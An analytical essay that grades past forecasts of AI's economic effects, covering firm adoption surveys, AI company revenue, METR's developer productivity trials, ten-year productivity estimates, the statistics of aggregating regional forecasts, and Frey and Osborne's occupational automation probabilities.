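Surveys also disagree about the level of adoption. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% of firms from December 2025 to May 2026. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper summarized in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, in which 78% of the American firms used some form of AI. The figure was 86% in Goldman Sachs's survey of small firms that had been through its training programme, but only 15% had fully built AI into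 their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). A forecast that half of American firms will use AI by 2027 would therefore already be correct by the working paper's measure, but far from correct by the Census Bureau's.

### Firms' forecasts of their own adoption

The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which makes it one of the few sources of repeated live forecasts of an effect of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, compares these expectations with what firms later reported. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations.

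The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Research Spotlight* reports an average error within 2 percentage points, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. A 2-point error is more serious when adoption is low, since it is over half of the 3.8% of firms that used AI in 2023 but about a tenth of the roughly 20% that used it in 2026.

TechInformed gives figures for the earliest and latest forecasts in the record. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A Federal Reserve note (2026) puts adoption at the end of 2025 at about 18%, so a forecast of no change would have been about three points too low, compared with about one point for the firms'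 forecast.

By then, firms had some skill at forecasting adoption six months ahead. But they were reporting their own plans, which requires little forecasting when a firm has already budgeted for a subscription. The survey has no comparable test of forecasts three years ahead, and many of the firms were unlikely to have plans that far ahead.

### Revenue in the 2025 survey

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who forecast most of the 2025 benchmark scores well, also forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but Epoch AI reports that the outcome was $30.4 billion.

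The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, which is still more than a quarter too low. Measured in ratios, the outdated figure accounts for about half of the miss. The other half arose because respondents underestimated growth, as revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

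Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, which would be much lower than December's revenue times twelve. Epoch AI doubts this explains much. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year. Anyone who multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate would have reached the same answer under either reading.

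The revenue forecast's error was 44% smaller than if it had assumed that revenue would stay at the figure in the survey. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast's error was only 23% smaller than if it had assumed no change. Epoch AI still calls the revenue miss the most striking result of the survey. The revenue forecast looks much worse than the SWE-bench Verified forecast partly because revenue, unlike a test score, has no ceiling.

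### Public concern and declared risk levels

Respondents instead overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% the year before. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for the respondents' forecast.

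Epoch AI thinks many forecasters just picked a small round number. Those who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses or safety worries to draw attention to AI. Even if the job losses had happened, poll respondents might have named unemployment as the problem instead of technology. A few chance answers could also noticeably change the result, because 0.6% of a thousand-person poll is six respondents.

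The survey used OpenAI's risk ratings to ask about dangerous uses of AI. Under a 2023 framework, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

| Risk area | Predicted change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Category removed |
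| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three related questions are too few to judge the respondents. The main error was on chemical and biological weapons. Many respondents doubted that models could devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and that happened sooner than they expected.

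OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so nobody can score that forecast. Whether a forecast about a company's declarations comes true depends on what the company decides to measure and publish as well as on what its models can do. Some respondents lowered their probabilities because they expected OpenAI to be reluctant to announce higher risks.

### METR's trial of AI programming tools

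METR's randomized trial in early 2025 is the cleanest test so far of productivity forecasts (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

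The team also described the study to experts in economics and machine learning and asked them to predict the result.

| Forecast | Change in time with AI | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| Developers | −24% | 43 |
| No effect | 0% | 19 |
| **Measured result** | +19% | |

AI made the developers slower, and every group would have done better by predicting no effect. The experts could earn up to $50, less a deduction that grew with the square of their error. By that formula, an expert who predicted a 39% saving would have received about $18, and one who predicted no effect about $49.

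Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the real effect could have been close to zero. All three forecasts are still far outside that range. Becker and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to other settings. These developers knew their code extremely well and their projects had high standards, which left less for AI to improve.

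After the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were wrong by about 39 percentage points, even though they had done the work themselves. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check productivity forecasts by asking people.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers were using agents, AI tools that work through a task with little supervision. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found savings of about 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer.

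METR considers its new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and it probably helped most on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

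The tools probably began to save time during 2025, so the forecasts that were badly wrong in the spring may have been less wrong by the winter. But the trial became harder to run as the tools improved, because fewer people agreed to work without them.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about AI's effect on their work. The median worker thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2026 figure for speed was higher, at 3, perhaps because people use AI for quick jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Repeating the survey in 2027 would show whether workers' estimates change as they expect, but not whether those estimates are correct.

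### Ten-year estimates of productivity

Forecasts for the whole economy use the same kind of multiplication as the invented example. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. This is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital that goes into it. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reconstructs the estimate from four inputs:

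- Language models could help with or take over about 20% of work, measured by wages.
- Automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of that. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
- Firms would save about 30% of the labour cost on those tasks.
- Labour is about half of what those tasks cost.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.7% over ten years

Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast since. In June 2026, he said in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that he expected about 0.55%, with firms profitably automating around 5% of tasks. He estimated that this would raise GDP by 1% to 1.5%.

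Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could raise American labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Productivity would then end the decade about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase would also more than double the growth rate of the decade to 2022, which was 1.3% a year according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*.

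The ten years in the Goldman Sachs estimate begin only after "widespread adoption", for which the bank gives no date. Its dated forecasts are much smaller, with a measurable effect on American GDP from 2027, rising to 0.4 percentage points of extra growth by 2034. If the effect rose in equal steps from zero in 2026, GDP would be about 1.8% higher by 2034. That isn't far above Acemoglu's 1% to 1.5%, although many people cite Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu as opposite ends of the debate.

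Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu still disagree about what happens later. Goldman Sachs thinks AI could eventually automate about 25% of work in advanced economies, five times Acemoglu's figure for the coming decade.

Erdil objects that Acemoglu bases his inputs on the AI of 2023 and holds its capabilities fixed for ten years. He points to a 2016 list of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. A similar estimate made that year would have left out most of what people now use AI for. Because Acemoglu multiplies his inputs together, doubling the first three would raise the result from 0.7% to 5.5%.

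Acemoglu agrees that much better AI would change the answer, and he told Lichtenberg that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence. He doubts that it is near, because current models do badly at work that depends on judgment and context. He and Erdil therefore disagree mainly about capabilities in the 2030s. Erdil is right that freezing AI at its present level is a strong assumption for a ten-year forecast, but his alternative, reasoning from the computing power of the human brain, also has no record of accurate economic forecasts.

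### What the data for 2026 can check

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | Researchers can rate tasks again for today's models, but not for those of 2034 |
| Share worth automating | 23% | Surveys count firms that use AI, and say little about how many tasks they automate |
| Labour cost saved | 30% | Trials cover a few kinds of work, with very different results |
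| Labour's share of cost | 50% | Labour received 53% of business output in the third quarter of 2026 |

The labour share is the only input that official statistics measure well, and it matters least to the argument. Even this statistic covers all business, not only the tasks that AI affects. Adoption surveys are a poor test of the second input because they count a firm as a user whether AI writes one advertisement a month or answers every customer.

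Another possible check comes from Goldman Sachs, which notes that electric motors and personal computers began to affect the economic statistics only once about half of the relevant businesses had adopted them. AI adoption is well short of half by the Census Bureau's measure, but it passed half some time ago by the measure in *Firm Data on AI*.

Output data don't show clearly whether AI has raised productivity either. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson credits AI for some of the recent growth, but The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* says that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure could account for the growth in GDP. The period of faster productivity growth also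 began three years before ChatGPT was released. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), productivity growth fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025. It was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so it slowed while AI use was spreading.

These figures are too imprecise to test Acemoglu's forecast, which implies a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. In November 2026, the statisticians revised their figure for a single quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change about ten times as large. The figures also can't yet be used to test Goldman Sachs's forecast, reported by The National (2023), that AI would add no more than 0.1 points to American growth until 2027. An extra 1.5 points a year would be large enough to notice, but that estimate applies only once adoption is widespread.

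Executives' estimates are closer to Acemoglu's. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity from 2023 to 2025. The average effect was 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year, as *High hopes* points out. The same executives expected 1.4% for 2026 to 2028 (2.3% in the United States), about five times the earlier effect, although 60% of firms still expected none. Repeating the survey in early 2029 could test this forecast, but only against executives' impressions.

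### Radiologists and driverless cars

In November 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Both dates have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places.

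Part of the error was about capability. By 2021, AI systems had matched radiologists in published tests of particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms. But a radiologist has to notice hundreds of problems, including ones that nobody asked about, in images from many kinds of machine. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

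The rest of the error was about deployment, and better software alone would not have prevented it. Hospitals need approval from regulators, someone has to be liable for mistakes, and radiologists also plan scans, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. Faster reading can increase the demand for radiologists if doctors respond by ordering more scans. Hinton's advice was sound only if the software read scans well enough, hospitals could deploy it, and it reduced the need for radiologists. A hospital that followed the advice in 2016 would have been short of specialists in 2026.

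Forecasts of driverless cars failed in a different way, by overestimating capability. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none by the end of that year. The main obstacle was that the software couldn't drive safely without a person watching. Deployment was a smaller obstacle, because Tesla had already sold about a million cars and could have updated their software remotely.

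Waymo, Google's sister company, had cars that could drive themselves in at least one place years before they were widely available. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, but five years later it had only a few thousand cars in a handful of American cities. Waymo had to buy and equip each car, win permission to operate and build depots, all of which takes time even when the software works. Limited capability also caused part of the delay, because a system that can drive in sunny Phoenix may not cope with snow.

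A 2016 forecast that driverless taxis would carry paying passengers somewhere by 2021 would have been right, but a forecast that they would replace most taxi drivers by then would have been badly wrong. A grader who checks only the final effect can't tell whether a forecast was wrong about capability or about adoption. The grader also has to check whether a system could do the whole task by the forecast date and how many people were using it.

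### Whether effects lag behind forecasts

Many people who follow AI believe that its capabilities arrive roughly when optimists expect, but that it becomes useful only when sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this view, with revenue as a possible counterexample. Radiology, METR's first trial and the slow start to adoption in 2023 also fit this view.

Whether AI's effects have lagged behind forecasts depends largely on whose forecasts are used. Productivity has fallen short of what enthusiasts expected, but not of Acemoglu's forecast or of Goldman Sachs's forecast of little effect before 2027. Adoption has recently kept up with firms' own expectations. Some forecasts of capabilities have also been poor, including Musk's forecasts about robotaxis.

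Revenue is a counterexample to the idea that all effects lag, since customers paid the three companies far more than some of the most optimistic forecasters expected. Epoch AI suggests that AI may be becoming useful faster than even those forecasters thought. That is plausible, because customers tend to cancel tools that don't help them. But firms also pay for experiments, and no one can tell from revenue alone how much of it comes from tools that have proved useful.

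Existing users were probably spending a lot more, and new business users weren't the main source of the revenue. The share of American firms using AI grew by 68% in the year before the Census question changed, according to the Federal Reserve's note, while the three companies' revenue grew by about 380% in 2025. The periods don't match exactly, and much of the revenue came from consumers and from abroad.

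Revenue can also grow fast while its effect on productivity is too small to see, so a forecaster could predict revenue perfectly and still learn almost nothing about national productivity. Annualized revenue of $30.4 billion is about 0.1% of American GDP. If all of it had come from American firms, and every dollar had produced two dollars of extra output, the gain would have been about 0.2% of GDP.

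## What combining smaller units does to forecast error

Many tests of forecasts about AI's effects use a single figure for a whole country. That figure can hide large differences in accuracy between the country's parts, as it did between industries when firms forecast their own AI adoption. A national forecast can be good even when every regional forecast is poor, because a forecast that is too high for Ohio can offset one that is too low for Texas.

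### How errors shrink in an average

Suppose a country has *n* regions of equal size, so the national error is the average of the regional errors. Each regional forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of *σ* and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The correlation between any two regions' errors is *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every forecast is off by the same amount.

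1. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are *n* variances of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*².
2. Taking the average divides the sum by *n*, and so divides its variance by *n*²:

variance of the average error = *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*

With 50 regions and regional errors of 20%, the typical national error is about 2.8% if the errors are independent, but about 11% if the correlation between them is 0.3.

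| Number of regions | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 6.4% | 11.0% |

Adding regions reduces forecast error much less when the regions' errors are correlated than when they are independent. At a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.3, each region's error behaves like the sum of a shared part of about 11% and a local part of about 17%, and averaging removes only the local part.

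Errors can also be negatively correlated. If AI companies have decided how many data centres to build but not where, a forecaster may get the national total exactly right and still get every state's number wrong, because any site one state loses goes to another.

Real regions differ in size, so their errors cancel less. If one of the 50 regions makes up 40% of the country and the rest share the other 60% equally, the national error is 8.2% instead of 2.8%, even with independent errors. In *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, Welsch and Kuh (1974) similarly noted that summing data from many firms improves economic estimates only if no firm is a large part of the total, but firm sizes are usually very unequal. AI revenue is an extreme case. The total in the AI Digest survey covered only three companies, so errors had little room to cancel.

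Travel data show how large the effect can be in practice. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, ran hindcasts of the nights Australians spent on domestic trips, up to two years ahead. They split the total into 56 series by purpose, state, and whether the trip was to a capital city. The forecasts for these series missed by 41.7% on average, but their sum missed the national total by only 6.9%. For 56 equal series with independent errors, the formula gives 5.6%. (The comparison is rough, because the series differ in size and small ones tend to have large percentage errors.)

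### Why errors in AI forecasts move together

Errors in forecasts of AI's effects are unlikely to cancel as well as those in the tourism forecasts did. A simple forecast of how many jobs AI will change in each state might multiply three numbers: the share of office work that AI will be able to do, the share of firms that will use it, and the number of office jobs in the state. The first two are usually national estimates applied unchanged to every state. If the adoption estimate is a quarter too high, all 50 forecasts are a quarter too high, and so is their sum. Only the number of office jobs is local, and official statistics measure that fairly well. Most of the error is therefore shared, and *ρ* could be close to 1.

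The capability assumption works the same way. If every state's forecast assumes that METR's task horizon will keep doubling every 131 days, a slowdown would make all the forecasts too high. Separate teams can also share an error if they rely on the same source, as many do on METR's measurements, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

Some errors add up instead of cancelling when forecasts are combined. If a developer asks three utilities to connect one planned data centre and each utility includes it in its forecast, the combined total counts the data centre three times.

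Forecasters can estimate *ρ* from past errors, but they need data from many years, not just many regions. One year of data from 50 states gives 50 observations of the local errors but only one of the shared error, and three years give only three of the shared error. A record of AI's effects that began in 2023 therefore provides little evidence of how large the shared error can be, even if it covers many small regions.

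### Accurate totals with offsetting changes

Real changes can cancel out, just as errors can. In this invented example, an occupation employs 10,000 people at both the start and the end of the year.

| Age | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| 26–40 | 4,000 | 4,100 | +2.5% |
| Over 40 | 5,000 | 5,100 | +2% |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |

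A forecast of no change in an occupation's total employment can be exactly right even if AI has greatly affected the occupation. For example, firms may have stopped hiring trainees and instead taken on experienced people who can check an AI system's work. A college that planned its courses around the flat total would then train too many people. Economists disagree about whether AI is having a similar effect on young workers in jobs exposed to it.

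The gains and losses may also stop offsetting each other. If the youngest group loses another 200 jobs the next year and the older groups stop growing, total employment falls by 2%. Scoring the first year's forecast separately for each age group would have given warning of this, even though the forecast was exactly right for the total. The "no change" forecast was wrong by 200 jobs for the youngest group and by 100 for each of the others.

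### Two mistakes with grouped data

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of concluding that a relationship between group averages also holds between the individuals in those groups. In an invented example, 60% of firms in Northland and 20% of firms in Southland use AI, and all firms are the same size.

| Region | Job growth at firms with AI | Job growth at firms without AI | Regional average |
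|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 3% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Southland | 0% | 2% | 1.6% |

Within each region, firms with AI grew more slowly than firms without it. Northland, the region with more AI, has faster job growth for some other reason. A forecaster who saw only the regional totals might still expect a firm that adopts AI to hire more.

The *modifiable areal unit problem* is that results can change when someone redraws the boundaries of the units, even though the underlying data don't. It is therefore a mistake to treat such a result as a fact about the places themselves. Suppose four towns sit at the corners of a square. The two western towns each gain 100 jobs and the two eastern towns each lose 100. If the government divides the area into a northern and a southern region, employment is flat in both, and a forecast of no change is exactly right. If it divides the area into a western and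 an eastern region, one gains 200 jobs and the other loses 200, so the same forecast is off by 200 jobs in each.

The ecological fallacy arises only in claims about individuals and can occur even when boundaries stay fixed, whereas the boundary problem can affect claims that are only about regions. Data on individual firms would expose the mistake about Northland, but the forecaster of the four towns should instead repeat the test with other boundaries. Occupations have boundaries too, so a forecast for "writers and editors" can be accurate while separate forecasts for writers and for editors both fail.

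### Adding up the parts or dividing the total

A forecaster who needs figures for both a country and its regions can work *bottom-up*, predicting each region and adding up the results, or *top-down*, predicting the national total and dividing it among the regions, usually by their past shares. According to OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of a forecasting textbook, the bottom-up method keeps all the information about individual units, but data on small units can be very noisy. The top-down method needs only one forecast, but it misses whatever is particular to each unit.

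*Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (Grunfeld and Griliches, 1960) challenged economists' once widespread assumption that more detail was better. In two cases, it found that equations for totals fitted past data better than equations for the separate units, though this did not show that they forecast better. In Hyndman and colleagues' summary, the paper argued that detailed data are prone to error, so forecasts made from the total may be more accurate. *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) replied that economists had a reason to prefer detail, because separate data contain more information than their sum.

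Later work partly supports both views. *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2006) explains that adding up forecasts of the parts improves on forecasting the total from its own past if the forecaster knows the process that generates the data. Forecasters never know that process, so they have to test which approach works. Hendry and Hubrich also suggest forecasting the total directly, using data on the parts as inputs. This improved their forecasts of inflation in the euro area and the United States in some situations but not in others.

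Whether it is better to use one equation for a total or separate equations for its parts can vary even within one data set. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse's *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* (1989) studied employment in 40 British industries. By its criterion, a single equation was slightly better for the 23 manufacturing industries, but separate equations were much better for all 40. A possible reason is that manufacturers resemble one another more than they resemble banks or farms, so combining them loses less information.

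The table gives each approach's average percentage error at each level in the Australian tourism hindcasts. The "combined" column is for a method that uses forecasts from every level.

| Level | Series | Top-down | Bottom-up | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1 | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Purpose of trip | 4 | 16.2% | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Purpose and state | 28 | 41.1% | 31.0% | 32.8% |
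| Purpose, state and type of place | 56 | 50.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |

Top-down was best only for the national total, and only slightly. Hyndman and colleagues think bottom-up did well because even the smallest series had strong trends and seasonal patterns, and that it would do worse with noisier data. Bottom-up also did better in most of the earlier comparisons they review, which cover quantities such as company earnings, telephone demand and GDP growth in 18 countries. One study they review found an exception when data on the smallest units were missing or unreliable.

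### Making forecasts agree across levels

If people forecast a country and its regions separately, the regional forecasts usually won't add up to the national one. *Reconciliation* adjusts the forecasts until they do. *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024) calls forecasts that add up in this way coherent. Suppose the national forecast is 100,000 AI-related jobs and the forecasts for the country's two regions are 50,000 and 38,000, which leaves a gap of 12,000. The combined method in the table above spreads the gap equally over the three forecasts, changing each by 4,000. The national forecast falls to 96,000 and the regional ones rise to 54,000 and 42,000, which add up to 96,000.

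An equal split does not account for how reliable each forecast is. A later method, MinT, adjusts each forecast by an amount based on estimates of the forecasts' errors. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) states that MinT and its extensions consistently beat simple bottom-up and top-down forecasts.

*The Nixtlaverse* (2026) gives a retail example in which one model's forecast of total sales was badly biased. Adding up the forecasts for the smallest units corrected the total but made the error at department level about five times as large. MinT, another reconciliation method, improved the forecasts at every level reported. With a second model, whose forecast of the total was almost unbiased, no reconciliation method made much difference.

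Forecasts for smaller units can add up to the forecast for the whole and still be wrong. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether reconciliation helps because it makes the numbers add up or because it combines information from different forecasts. It also shows that combining information can improve forecasts that already add up. But if 50 state forecasts and a national forecast all use the same AI adoption estimate, there is little new information to combine. Reconciliation would then make the forecasts add up, but they would still share any error in that estimate.

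Bottom-up forecasting is better when each unit has a long, reliable record and the units are changing in different ways. Top-down forecasting is better when data on the units are sparse and each unit's share of the total is stable, or when only the total matters. Reconciling forecasts from different levels is worthwhile when they draw on different information and there is enough history to estimate their errors.

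Forecasts of AI's effects fit none of these conditions well. Local records are short and noisy, which favours top-down forecasting, but AI may change the local shares that top-down forecasts rely on. If a state averaged 10% of the country's data-centre demand over the past decade but now has 20%, applying the average share to a perfect national forecast predicts only half of the state's demand.

### Testing at the scale of the decision

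The variance formula also shows that the same national error can come from very different regional errors, so a national record is weak evidence of regional accuracy. If national forecasts have had a typical error of 5% and the country has 50 equal regions, the typical regional error is 5% if the regional errors are all identical, about 9% if *ρ* is 0.3, and about 35% if the errors are independent.

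A forecaster who knows the average trend exactly can still have little skill at predicting smaller units. Suppose employment in some occupation grows by 5% a year on average, and each of 50 regions also has an independent shock of 20%. A forecaster predicts 5% growth everywhere. Measured by squared error, the skill of this forecast relative to a forecast of no change is 0.76 for the country but only 0.06 for a single region, where the shocks are much larger than the trend.

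Someone who knows which states are winning data-centre projects from their neighbours may forecast individual states well. But this gives them no advantage in forecasting national demand, because one state's gain is offset by its neighbour's loss.

A method's accuracy at one scale is therefore not enough to show that it will be accurate at another. A state planning job training needs to see how the method's past forecasts for states compared with a state-level baseline. Without that record, the state forecast is untested, even if the national forecast has been right every year.

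## Forecasts for occupations and industries

One set of forecasts for individual occupations is old enough for several tests. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that machines could take over each of 702 American occupations, and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Newspapers and governments have quoted the figure since, and other researchers have applied the probabilities to dozens of other countries.

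### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstruct the method in four stages:

1. Frey and Osborne picked 70 occupations that they felt confident about classifying. With a group of machine-learning experts at a workshop in Oxford, they labelled 37 of them fully automatable and 33 not.
2. From O*NET, a US government database that describes the work in each occupation, they took nine characteristics to represent three obstacles to automation: physical dexterity, creativity and social skill.
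3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels, on those nine characteristics of the 70 occupations. The classifier then gave all 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk, which came to 47% of workers.

The experts had to judge whether machines could do the work, given enough data, but not whether employers would buy the machines. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace the high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and suggested a period of perhaps a decade or two.

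Many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. For example, *Oops*, a critique from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of American jobs within 20 years.

Even as a statement about feasibility, the figure depends heavily on the cut-off in the last stage, and the choice of 0.7 is arbitrary. Using the same probabilities, Coelli and Borland put 64% of workers at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, and 31% with 0.9.

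The labels are also doubtful. Frey and Osborne's group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and giving advice. The classifier also gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need manual dexterity, which the study had treated as an obstacle to automation.

Arntz and colleagues published a rival estimate that only 9% of American jobs were at risk. They used the tasks that individual workers reported, reasoning that two people with the same job title may do different work. Coelli and Borland doubt that this explains the lower figure. The data behind it grouped workers into only 39 broad occupations, which blurs the differences between safe and risky jobs.

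### Tests against employment

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with changes in employment between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7% in high-risk occupations and about 11% in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicted growth better than this two-way split. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by about 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

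Ten years before Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane had published a much simpler classification, which sorted jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. From 2013 to 2018, employment in routine cognitive jobs, such as office and sales work, grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. Frey and Osborne's probabilities had some predictive value on their own, but Coelli and Borland could not detect any once they took these groups into account.

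ITIF looked at a longer period, from 2013 to the end of 2021, and found that riskier occupations were slightly more likely to lose jobs. It reports this as a "negative correlation" of 0.26 between the risk of job loss and actual job loss, which would literally mean the opposite, so the figure must be a correlation of −0.26 between risk and employment growth. The risk ranking therefore explained only about 7% of the variation in employment growth (0.26²). For example, the number of insurance underwriters, rated among the occupations at highest risk, grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, rated the safest, fell by 8.9%.

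*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in July 2026, reports a test covering 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. These appear to be simple averages, in which an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. One of the 36 high-risk occupations was fashion and other models, where employment rose by 131%. Without that occupation, the average fall in the high-risk group would be about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

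The low-risk average is fragile too, since half of the 16 low-risk occupations shrank and the median change was close to zero. The test also covers only 70 occupations, which Broady and colleagues chose for their extremely high or low scores on a separate measure of AI use, so it can't show how well the ranking works across all 702. The pandemic also falls in the middle of the period.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined employment since 1999, and its own projections to 2029, in occupations that writers on automation often give as examples of jobs under threat. It found little support for the idea that job losses in these occupations were accelerating or had departed from earlier trends.

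### Whether the ranking, the level or the timing failed

As a forecast of job losses, Frey and Osborne's 2013 study was badly wrong about the level. About nine years later, ITIF counted 16 million more American jobs than in 2013. The timing is harder to grade because Frey and Osborne write "perhaps a decade or two" in one place, which would run to 2033 at the latest, and an "unspecified number of years" in another. Without a firm date, the forecast has no definite lead time, and nobody can show that it missed its deadline. Its ranking of occupations by risk did slightly better than chance.

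All of this tests a forecast of employment, which Frey and Osborne said they weren't making. Employment is a poor test of technical feasibility, for reasons the Bureau of Labor Statistics sets out. Partly automated warehouses may lower prices so much that online shopping grows and warehouses need more people. Employers may give workers new tasks when machines take over the old ones. A growing population also needs more of most services. An occupation can therefore be automatable and still grow, or shrink for reasons unrelated to machines.

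A fairer test would be whether machines can now do the work. Microsoft researchers used 200,000 conversations from 2024 with the AI assistant Copilot to score occupations by how widely and successfully people use it for each occupation's activities. Broady and colleagues compared those scores with the older probabilities.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Copilot score | Employment, 2019–24 |
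|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 0.40 | −51% |
| Models | 98% | 0.35 | +131% |
| Roofers | 90% | 0.01 | +5% |
| Technical writers | 89% | 0.38 | +9% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.49 | −9% |
| Mathematicians | 5% | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 0.45 | +4% |

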